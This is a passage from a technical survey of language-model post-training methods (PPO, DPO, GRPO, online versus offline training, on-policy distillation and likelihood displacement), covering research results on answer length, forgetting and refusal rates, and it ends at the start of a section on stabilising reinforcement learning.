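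The models in these comparisons are also small and mostly old. The largest has 14 billion parameters, and the most detailed evidence on length and refusals comes from LLaMA-7B. The methods' rankings changed between LLaMA and Qwen2, and between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so there is little basis for assuming that any of them hold for the much larger models people use in late 2026.

Even the last stretch of pretraining can affect how a model responds to post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two models that differed only in their final 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were general web text for one and text about safety for the other. Both then went through the same SFT and the same GRPO training on a number puzzle. The rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 18.2 points in the model trained on general web text and by 10.5 points in the one trained on safety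 text. Someone comparing GRPO on one of these models with DPO on the other would have mistaken the effect of pretraining for a difference between the algorithms.

Automatic judges tend to score longer answers higher, which can change how two methods rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that DPO leads ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 20.0% to 17.8% without a correction for length, while ORPO leads by 24.1% to 23.4% with it. Both differences are within the margin of error, but the shift toward ORPO is consistent with Janiak and colleagues' finding that DPO produces wordier answers.

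When training stops has a similar influence. Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes over the prompts and tested it along the way. Its score on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass. Math accuracy peaked after one pass, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was still rising after three. A team that chose its checkpoint by win rate alone would release the most heavily optimized model, and might attribute that model's habits to PPO rather than to the longer training.

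The most direct remedy is to compare methods at the same KL divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest, plotting win rate against KL divergence for all eight losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses reach higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but their confidence intervals overlap. The plots cover only offline methods and use only a judge's verdicts. Plotting answer length, agreement and refusals against KL divergence for PPO, DPO and GRPO would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the algorithm.

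## Training on stored answers or on the model's own

DPO takes less compute than PPO largely because it trains on a fixed dataset. The model doesn't have to write answers during training, which is the slowest step of PPO. Developers can also read and filter the answers beforehand and rerun the same data with other settings. When a model trains on its own answers instead, each update changes the next batch, so an early error can affect the rest of training.

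The drawback of training on stored answers is that the model gets no feedback on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, describes the result as compounding error. If the model makes an early mistake of a kind absent from the stored answers, it has to continue from text its training never covered, and it drifts further from the stored answers with every token. The article also cites research in which models that imitated a stronger model's answers picked up its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Preference pairs have a similar weakness. If the model would never write either answer in a pair, learning which one is better may do little to improve the answers it gives users.

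### The same loss with two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much it matters whether a model trains on stored answers or its own in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained models with the IPO loss in two ways. Offline runs used stored pairs of answers. In online runs, the policy generated two answers to each prompt, a preference model chose the better one, and the same loss updated the policy. This is a cleaner comparison than PPO against DPO because neither version has a value network or clipped updates.

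The experiment needed a known standard of quality, so it used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human judges. This model learned from the original human labels and then relabeled every dataset. Offline policies trained directly on the new labels. For the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then judged the policy's answers. The smaller preference model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. The online runs therefore had no extra information about the golden model's preferences, only an imperfect copy of that model, so it was not obvious that they would do better.

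Tang and colleagues measured quality as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy, using the golden model to pick each winner, and plotted it against KL divergence from the SFT model. They used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, the usual sign of over-optimization. The online runs generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. A difference in the amount of optimization cannot easily explain the lead, because the comparison holds KL divergence fixed.

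Offline training came out behind even though it was tried with many more settings. Every online run in the main comparison used 4,000 steps, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta=0.1$. The offline runs covered three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, and their results were pooled. This counts against the idea that the better method must be the harder one to tune. The online settings did come from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on summarization, but nobody retuned them for the other three datasets. The result is also weak evidence about PPO, whose value network is a source of instability that online IPO lacks.

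A higher win rate here means closer agreement with the simulated judge. Tang and colleagues did not measure length, sycophancy or refusals separately. If a judge scored flattering answers higher, the method with the higher win rate would presumably also produce more flattery.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training outperforms offline training only because the policy sees a wider variety of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them as an offline dataset. Performance improved little over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. With the pairs in their original order, offline training reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because every update is the same. Performance dropped only when the pairs were heavily shuffled. The policy apparently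 benefits from seeing answers at about the point in training when it would write them itself.

Another possibility is that the stored answers were too poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs of answers generated by the final online policy. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that generated them. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that supplies its data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data could contain any possible answer.

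They also asked whether offline policies were worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Preference models were more accurate at this than policies of the same size, but accuracy did not predict how well a policy wrote. Online policies wrote better answers than offline ones, even though their accuracy at ranking the stored pairs stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. A falling DPO loss mainly shows that the policy is getting better at ranking stored pairs, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of a better assistant.

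Online training's lead might also have come from the contrastive loss, which pushes one answer up and another down. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing that loss with plain imitation of the preferred answer in each pair. Online training kept its lead on two of three datasets, and on Chatbot Arena online and offline training performed about equally. With this simpler loss, training on the shuffled online data did nearly match online training, so variety of answers seems to matter more when the loss has no contrast.

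Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. It is unclear whether the gap would close in the much larger models of 2026.

Data close to the starting model did help offline training. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better than pairs of answers from an early and a late stage of online training, even though the early-and-late pairs contained better answers and a clear contrast. The original pairs were also hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on those same answers. For a developer who wants to stay offline, this suggests having the model write the answers itself just before training.

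### When reinforcement learning and DPO part ways

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward model. None of Tang and colleagues' policies seems to have come near it. A policy at the optimum would rank its own answers correctly, but theirs did not rank their own answers significantly better than chance.

Even perfect optimization would not guarantee agreement, because the derivation assumes a policy that can represent every possible distribution over answers. A real model has a limited number of weights, and raising the probability of one answer changes the probability of others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

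$$e^{-\theta},\quad e^{\theta},\quad 1.$$

At the start $\theta=0$, so each answer has a one-third probability and the average reward is 1. Suppose almost all the stored pairs contain the middling answer and the worst one. The policy should favor the middling answer, but it can do so only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best answer less likely. At $\beta=2$, DPO raises $\theta$ to about 0.5. The probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls to 0.88. If most pairs had contained the best answer and the middling one, DPO would have lowered $\theta$, and the average reward would have risen.

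The failure can occur even when the data is plentiful and correctly labeled. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ in both cases, because it optimizes the average reward directly. DPO's result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise concludes that DPO and reinforcement learning may produce very different policies depending on the data.

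Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number for each stored answer, which accounts for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Some of DPO's weakness may therefore be fixable without generating new answers, although exam accuracy is weak evidence of an assistant's manners or honesty.

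DPO does not always come off worse in theory. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited:

| | Policy can represent the best behavior | Policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Both methods reach the same result | Reinforcement learning does at least as well |
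| **Reward model cannot** | DPO does at least as well | Either can do better |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weak part, because it doesn't use one. When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, reinforcement learning and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO, which trains on the model's own new answers, can beat both. When only the policy is limited, DPO may do worse than reinforcement learning even if it trains on new answers.

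Which of these cases fits a real assistant is an empirical question, but Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to be the bottleneck. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how much reward the possible continuations will bring, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. This is harder to learn from limited data than a score. If the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the reward model's squared error on $n$ comparisons can fall as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can fall no faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's error would be roughly 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

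The proof covers only two-token answers and an estimator that is restricted to $k$ features and hard to compute. The paper also analyzes a practical estimator, but the guarantee for it is too loose to establish an advantage at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies.

Their experiments on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large fit the broader pattern. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

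### Refreshing the answers during DPO

DPO can train on newly written answers as well as stored ones. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system ranks them, and a good and a bad one form a new preference pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model writing the answers was updated, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online runs, the latest model wrote new answers for every update, and in semi-online runs, the answers came from a copy of the model that was replaced every few updates. Even the offline answers were the model's own, so the experiment mainly tests how much it matters that the answers go out of date during training.

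A program checked the answers to math problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. For the models trained on ordinary requests, it also gives results on ArenaHard and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, both judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
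| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The answers could be slightly out of date, since replacing the copy of the model that wrote them only every 100 updates still gave 58.9% on MATH-500. This affects the cost of training because many machines can write answers in parallel between replacements without waiting for the next update. Each DPO update also needs only two answers per prompt, whereas GRPO trains on a whole group.

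Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DPO training was often unstable and suddenly diverged. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common. On ordinary requests, refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable to use. On math, runs that never updated the reference model risked collapsing to very short answers. Moving from offline to online DPO improves performance but requires some of the tuning that DPO was supposed to avoid.

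The behavioral results also depended on the reward. When the reward model scored the answers, they tended to grow longer over training. Online DPO on ordinary requests alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on ordinary requests and math together avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Fresh answers let the model improve faster on whatever the reward measures, but they didn't preserve a skill that the reward left out.

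### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The update uses the per-token advantage

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A token gets a positive advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a negative one if the probability is lower. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence from the student to the teacher on the student's own text. This method gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer.

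Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treats it as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but barely penalize the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens. The training signal therefore shows where the reasoning went wrong, as well as that it was wrong.

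On-policy distillation also takes little computing. The article reproduces figures from the Qwen3 technical report, in which a model trained on stored teacher answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a math competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more stored answers would take 9 to 30 times as much computing, but it extrapolated the figure for stored answers.

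Thinking Machines Lab calls the training signal "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This avoids the errors of a separate reward model but keeps the teacher's faults. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning with no reward for brevity or correctness, and its performance held up. If brevity can pass from teacher to student, padding or flattery plausibly can too. A developer may get good behavior cheaply by distilling from a well-behaved teacher, but someone has to produce that teacher first.

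Newer work raises doubts about whether on-policy distillation is dependable as well as cheap. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's probabilities as an implicit reward and argues that their reliability needs checking on the student's own answers. Those probabilities may be a poor guide to the quality of text that the teacher would never have written. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, describes the token-by-token signal as surprisingly brittle in long tasks.

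Implementations also differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes versions that compare the whole vocabulary, only the most likely tokens, or just the token that the student wrote. Comparing more tokens gives a richer signal but takes more memory. According to the same paper, success requires that the two models have compatible ways of reasoning and that the teacher have abilities the student has not already met in training, so a higher benchmark score alone does not make a model a good teacher.

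### Why on-policy training forgets less

An assistant usually goes through several stages of training, and each can damage what earlier ones taught, including its refusals and its honesty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much damage SFT and GRPO do. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and then tested its older skills. The tests included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. As the model improved at the new task, its older skills hardly changed with GRPO but declined substantially with SFT.

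Shenfeld and colleagues added two more methods to the comparison and found that the difference between GRPO and SFT came from the source of the answers, not from negative feedback on wrong ones, which SFT lacks. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. The other, SimPO on stored pairs, makes wrong answers less likely, but it behaved like SFT.

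Their explanation is that a task can be solved in many ways, and the training data affect which solution a model learns. A model that trains on its own answers reinforces the successful ones it already writes, so it tends toward a solution near its starting point. Stored answers can move it to a distant solution that is no better. In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). In their language models the figure was 71%. When they chose the stored labels to keep that divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fixed data can therefore work well if fitting them requires little unnecessary change to the model.

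This result seems at odds with that of Tang and colleagues, who found a gap between online and offline training at equal KL divergence, but the two studies measured different things. Distance from the starting model may largely determine how much a model forgets, while the source of the answers it trains on also affects how well it learns a new preference. If so, comparing methods at equal KL divergence would remove most differences in forgetting but not all differences in behavior.

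Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting, so the penalty did not explain why the models kept old skills. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models never reached the same performance on the new task.

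Their result is surprising given the usual account of the two objectives. As Lambert explains, SFT averages its loss over answers from the data, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers. SFT therefore penalizes a model for missing any kind of answer in the data, whereas reinforcement learning lets it settle on one kind, which might be expected to erase the others. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves. When the model had a single peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, because the peak had to move. When the model had separate peaks for old and new knowledge, reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old one. They argue that a real language model is more like the two-peaked case.

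Their most useful finding for developers is that SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model rewrote the training answers only once per pass through the data, at the start. Correct answers sampled once from the starting model did not prevent forgetting. When Thinking Machines Lab taught Qwen3-8B the contents of company documents, mixing in chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat abilities better than mixing in answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

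It is less certain how far this protection extends to refusals. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets in their measure of forgetting, but they average the scores with those from math, knowledge and instruction-following tests, so a stable average could hide a change in refusals. Both models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* refused fewer harmful requests after training that included GRPO, so a developer who trains on-policy still has to test refusals after each stage.

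## How preference losses can lower the probability of good answers

A DPO run can appear to be going well while the model becomes less likely to write the answers that judges preferred. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

### The same loss from opposite changes

Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.30, which leaves 0.40 for everything else it might write. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the DPO loss simplifies to $\log(1+p_l/p_w)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the policy's current probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. Two very different policies can then have the same loss:

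| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer gains | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.095 |
| Both answers lose | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.835 | 0.095 |

In both outcomes, the chosen answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one. But in the second, users get the chosen answer half as often as before training, and about five times in six they get an answer that no judge compared with another.

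The loss permits this outcome, but that doesn't explain why training would reach it, since each update does push the chosen answer up. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every answer, a small step on this pair would always raise the chosen answer's probability. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so pushing the rejected answer down can drag the chosen one down too. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those weights. One small step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

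$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The squared length of the chosen answer's gradient measures how much the update directly raises that answer's probability, and the inner product of the two gradients measures how much of this is offset by lowering the rejected answer's probability. The chosen answer loses probability when the second effect is larger, which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. Similar answers tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. Rejected answers tend to have longer gradients when they are long or the model already assigns them low probability.

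The second condition becomes easier to meet as training continues, because the rejected answers keep getting less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable answer also lowers the probability of most other answers and raises that of the model's most likely output.

### An answer outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

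$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, even though the third answer appears nowhere in the data.

PPO's objective excludes this policy because its KL term compares the policy with the reference model on every answer the policy generates. For the third answer, that term includes $0.9\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite. The formula for the optimal policy also gives the third answer zero probability, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability, here zero, by a finite number. DPO uses the reference model only on the two stored answers, so its loss has no term for the third.

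This is consistent with the derivation of DPO, in which both methods share one optimum, because the derivation assumes that the recorded choices determine the reward of every answer. A single pair does not determine every reward, so many policies minimize the loss equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given dataset, every policy PPO can arrive at also minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO cannot arrive at every policy that does. Their proof does not show which of the policies with minimal loss a training run would find.

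The exact zero in the example also makes PPO look safer than it is. Real language models give every answer some probability. If the third answer started at one in a million, the KL term would penalize raising its probability but not prevent it. At $\beta=0.1$, the answer would become as likely as the good one if the reward model overrated it by about 1.3 points. Xu and colleagues saw a reward model overrate answers in a small test with eight prompts and eight answers. PPO's KL penalty kept those answers rare, while DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

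### Refusal training that reduced refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "likelihood displacement", reports the best-known experiments on it in real language models. The researchers asked models for one-token answers on whether they agreed with a statement, and trained them with DPO on a single prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted toward "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

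Displacement can also be harmless. When the same Llama model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors that represent the model's output tokens. The update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and what remains can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

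A later experiment used DPO on a realistic task, to try to make two moderately safe chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Refusals were preferred over harmful answers, and a reward model broke ties. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

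The preference pairs probably caused this. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a nearly identical one, much as it had with "Never" and "No". Razin and colleagues found similar damage when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

To find the troublesome pairs in advance, they add up the model's internal vectors over all positions in each answer, giving $H_w$ for the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute a similarity score:

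$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The score uses the gradient condition above with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts displacement. In tests on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, training on higher-scoring groups lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. A model can represent two answers almost identically even when their wording differs, and the number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, hardly predicted displacement.

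Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less. DPO did not have this problem on human-labeled answers from various models. So a model's own answers can be too similar to form useful pairs, even though they make good training data in other respects.

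These 2024 results come from small models and a dataset that was unusually prone to the problem. When Janiak and colleagues added safety pairs to ordinary ones, DPO made their model answer far fewer harmful requests. Razin and colleagues themselves expect displacement to be mostly benign in general instruction-following.

### Replications and repairs

Later work has reproduced the fall in probability many times, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that the lost probability moves to answers outside the data. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured where the probability went. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 on average, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. That of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45, which looks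 like an improvement. Unrelated answers lost even more than the rejected ones, while the model's top-ranked output gained 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect.

Mouiche and Bahi used the same setup to compare several fixes. IPO aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO ties the log-ratios to fixed targets. DPO-Shift weakens the push against all rejected answers on a common schedule, while their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens it only for rejected answers that have already become very unlikely. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

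| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ranking these runs by margin would put the two with the worst side effects first and Cal-DPO last. The methods that limit the margin or the push against unlikely answers avoid most of the damage, so it is not inevitable in offline training. The long training, five or six passes over the data, may partly explain the size of DPO's losses. IPO does not always prevent the problem, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with it too.

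Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined the individual tokens of each answer after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but that of the token that fell most in an answer typically dropped by about 10. Since an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, one or two such tokens can make the whole answer thousands of times less likely while the model still writes much the same text. This would explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while lowering the probability of the chosen ones.

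Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, averaged per token, near its starting value. With the penalty, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for plain DPO. Its average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests was 3.0 points above the starting model's, while plain DPO's was 3.3 points below. Keeping the chosen answer probable is evidently not enough to make a good assistant, because two older methods designed to do this did much worse on AlpacaEval 2. DPOP, which penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability below its reference value, scored 15.9%, below the starting model's 18.8%, and DPO with an added SFT term scored 4.1%.

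Researchers also disagree about filtering. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping the difficult pairs and reports better results than either of those older repairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses near-identical pairs as noisy hints about the direction of improvement instead of feeding them to a margin loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation to get losses that resist the effect. No repair has become standard, and most add a setting to tune, so they lose some of DPO's simplicity.

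### Longer answers and a smaller vocabulary

Probability lost during training can change habits unrelated to the preference data. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, July 2026) found this in a model for therapy conversations with autistic children. The training was meant to stop the model from affirming a child's mistakes, such as the claim that excavators have wings. The researchers ran DPO on an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 912 short pairs that differed only in the words that mattered. GPT-4.1 judged 58% of answers free of sycophancy before DPO and 87% after.

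The answers also nearly doubled in length, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens on average, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. In one example, the model corrected the child and then repeatedly asked "What type of machine is it?" Lai and colleagues traced this to the token that ends an answer. Where the reference answer stopped, the DPO model gave that token a much lower probability than the SFT model did, so it often kept going. DPO had also shifted the probabilities of words that appeared in both the preferred and rejected answers, though these words carried no information about the preference.

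The choice of loss affected answer length more than the similarity of the paired answers did. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers freely, so that the two had less text in common, DPO's answers were slightly longer still, at 19.2 tokens. SimPO, trained on the original pairs, produced answers of 7.9 tokens with hardly any repetition, though on this model it removed less sycophancy. Lai and colleagues' own variant, which doubles the weight of the differing words in the rejected answer and halves that of the common ones, kept answers at 7.8 tokens and raised the sycophancy-free share to 92%. The evidence covers only brief Chinese dialogues in one specialty, but it shows that DPO can make a model wordier even when the judges don't prefer longer answers.

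Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, saw a different side effect when they trained Gemma-3-12B to avoid overused words and phrases, such as the character name "Elara". They trained with DPO and with their own method, FTPO, on the same pairs, and stopped each once the model preferred the alternative over the overused wording in 85% of cases. Unlike DPO, FTPO stops widening the gap once the alternative leads by a set margin, and it keeps the scores of all other tokens near their original values. The table gives results for three lists of banned phrases. Lexical diversity measures the variety of words, with the original model set at 100. GPT-5 graded writing quality and gave the original model 67.8.

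| Banned phrases | Phrases removed, DPO | Phrases removed, FTPO | Diversity, DPO | Diversity, FTPO | Quality, DPO | Quality, FTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82% | 92% | 91 | 101 | 63.0 | 68.9 |
| 4,000 | 81% | 90% | 82 | 98 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| 8,000 | 81% | 83% | 74 | 95 | 54.6 | 67.5 |

DPO removed fewer of the phrases and did more harm to the rest of the vocabulary. Raising its $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the harm but also weakened the suppression. The task is a severe test because it lowers the probability of the tokens a model is most likely to produce. The reported DPO results also cover only one model.

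When Paech and colleagues relaxed the margin at which FTPO stops pushing the preferred and banned tokens apart, writing quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6. When they instead removed the part of the loss that anchors those tokens, quality fell to 39.7, and the scores of the preferred tokens went down instead of up. The data and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, so the damage came from loosening or removing limits on how far training could move the scores.

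### Displacement in reinforcement learning

GRPO also lowers the probability of answers that score below their group's average, and it has a milder version of the same problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to one math question at a time. For many questions the correct answers barely gained probability, and for some they lost it. Gains were weakest when the wrong answers were almost right, because the update penalized sound reasoning steps along with the error. Removing the penalties made correct answers more probable but lowered average test performance by 1.3%, so training seems to need some penalty on bad answers.

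The effect can be much worse when a model works in several steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, correct answers steadily lost probability while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed level. Soon afterwards the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. By then, many wrong answers began with the same good search query as the right ones, so training was penalizing the query too. Earlier work had found PPO comparatively stable on this kind of task, so removing PPO's value network may make training less stable here.

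### Reading a smooth loss curve

A smoothly falling DPO loss shows only that the model is ranking the stored pairs better and that training has avoided gross failures, such as a learning rate so high that the loss diverges. It does not show whether the chosen answers became more probable, which outputs gained any probability they lost, or what the model now writes.

Plotting the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately requires no extra model computation, because the loss already uses both, and it would have exposed the fall in Mouiche and Bahi's runs. But such a fall is only a warning sign. Im and colleagues' model improved while its chosen answers became less probable, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments a similar fall could mean a harmless change of capitalization or a reversal from "No" to "Yes". To distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, a developer has to sample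 answers at several points during training and check their length, repetition and refusal rate. DPO was meant to avoid generating text, but sampling a few hundred answers per checkpoint takes far less computation than a PPO run.

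## What keeps reinforcement learning stable, and what it then optimizes

Because PPO and GRPO train on answers the model has just generated, one bad update can worsen the training data for the next, and a run can fail suddenly. Entropy may drop until the model gives nearly the same answer every time, or jump until its answers no longer make sense.

Developers rely mainly on five techniques to prevent such collapses. Each can also affect how the assistant behaves, but researchers have measured this far less often than the effects on stability.

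### Five devices against collapse

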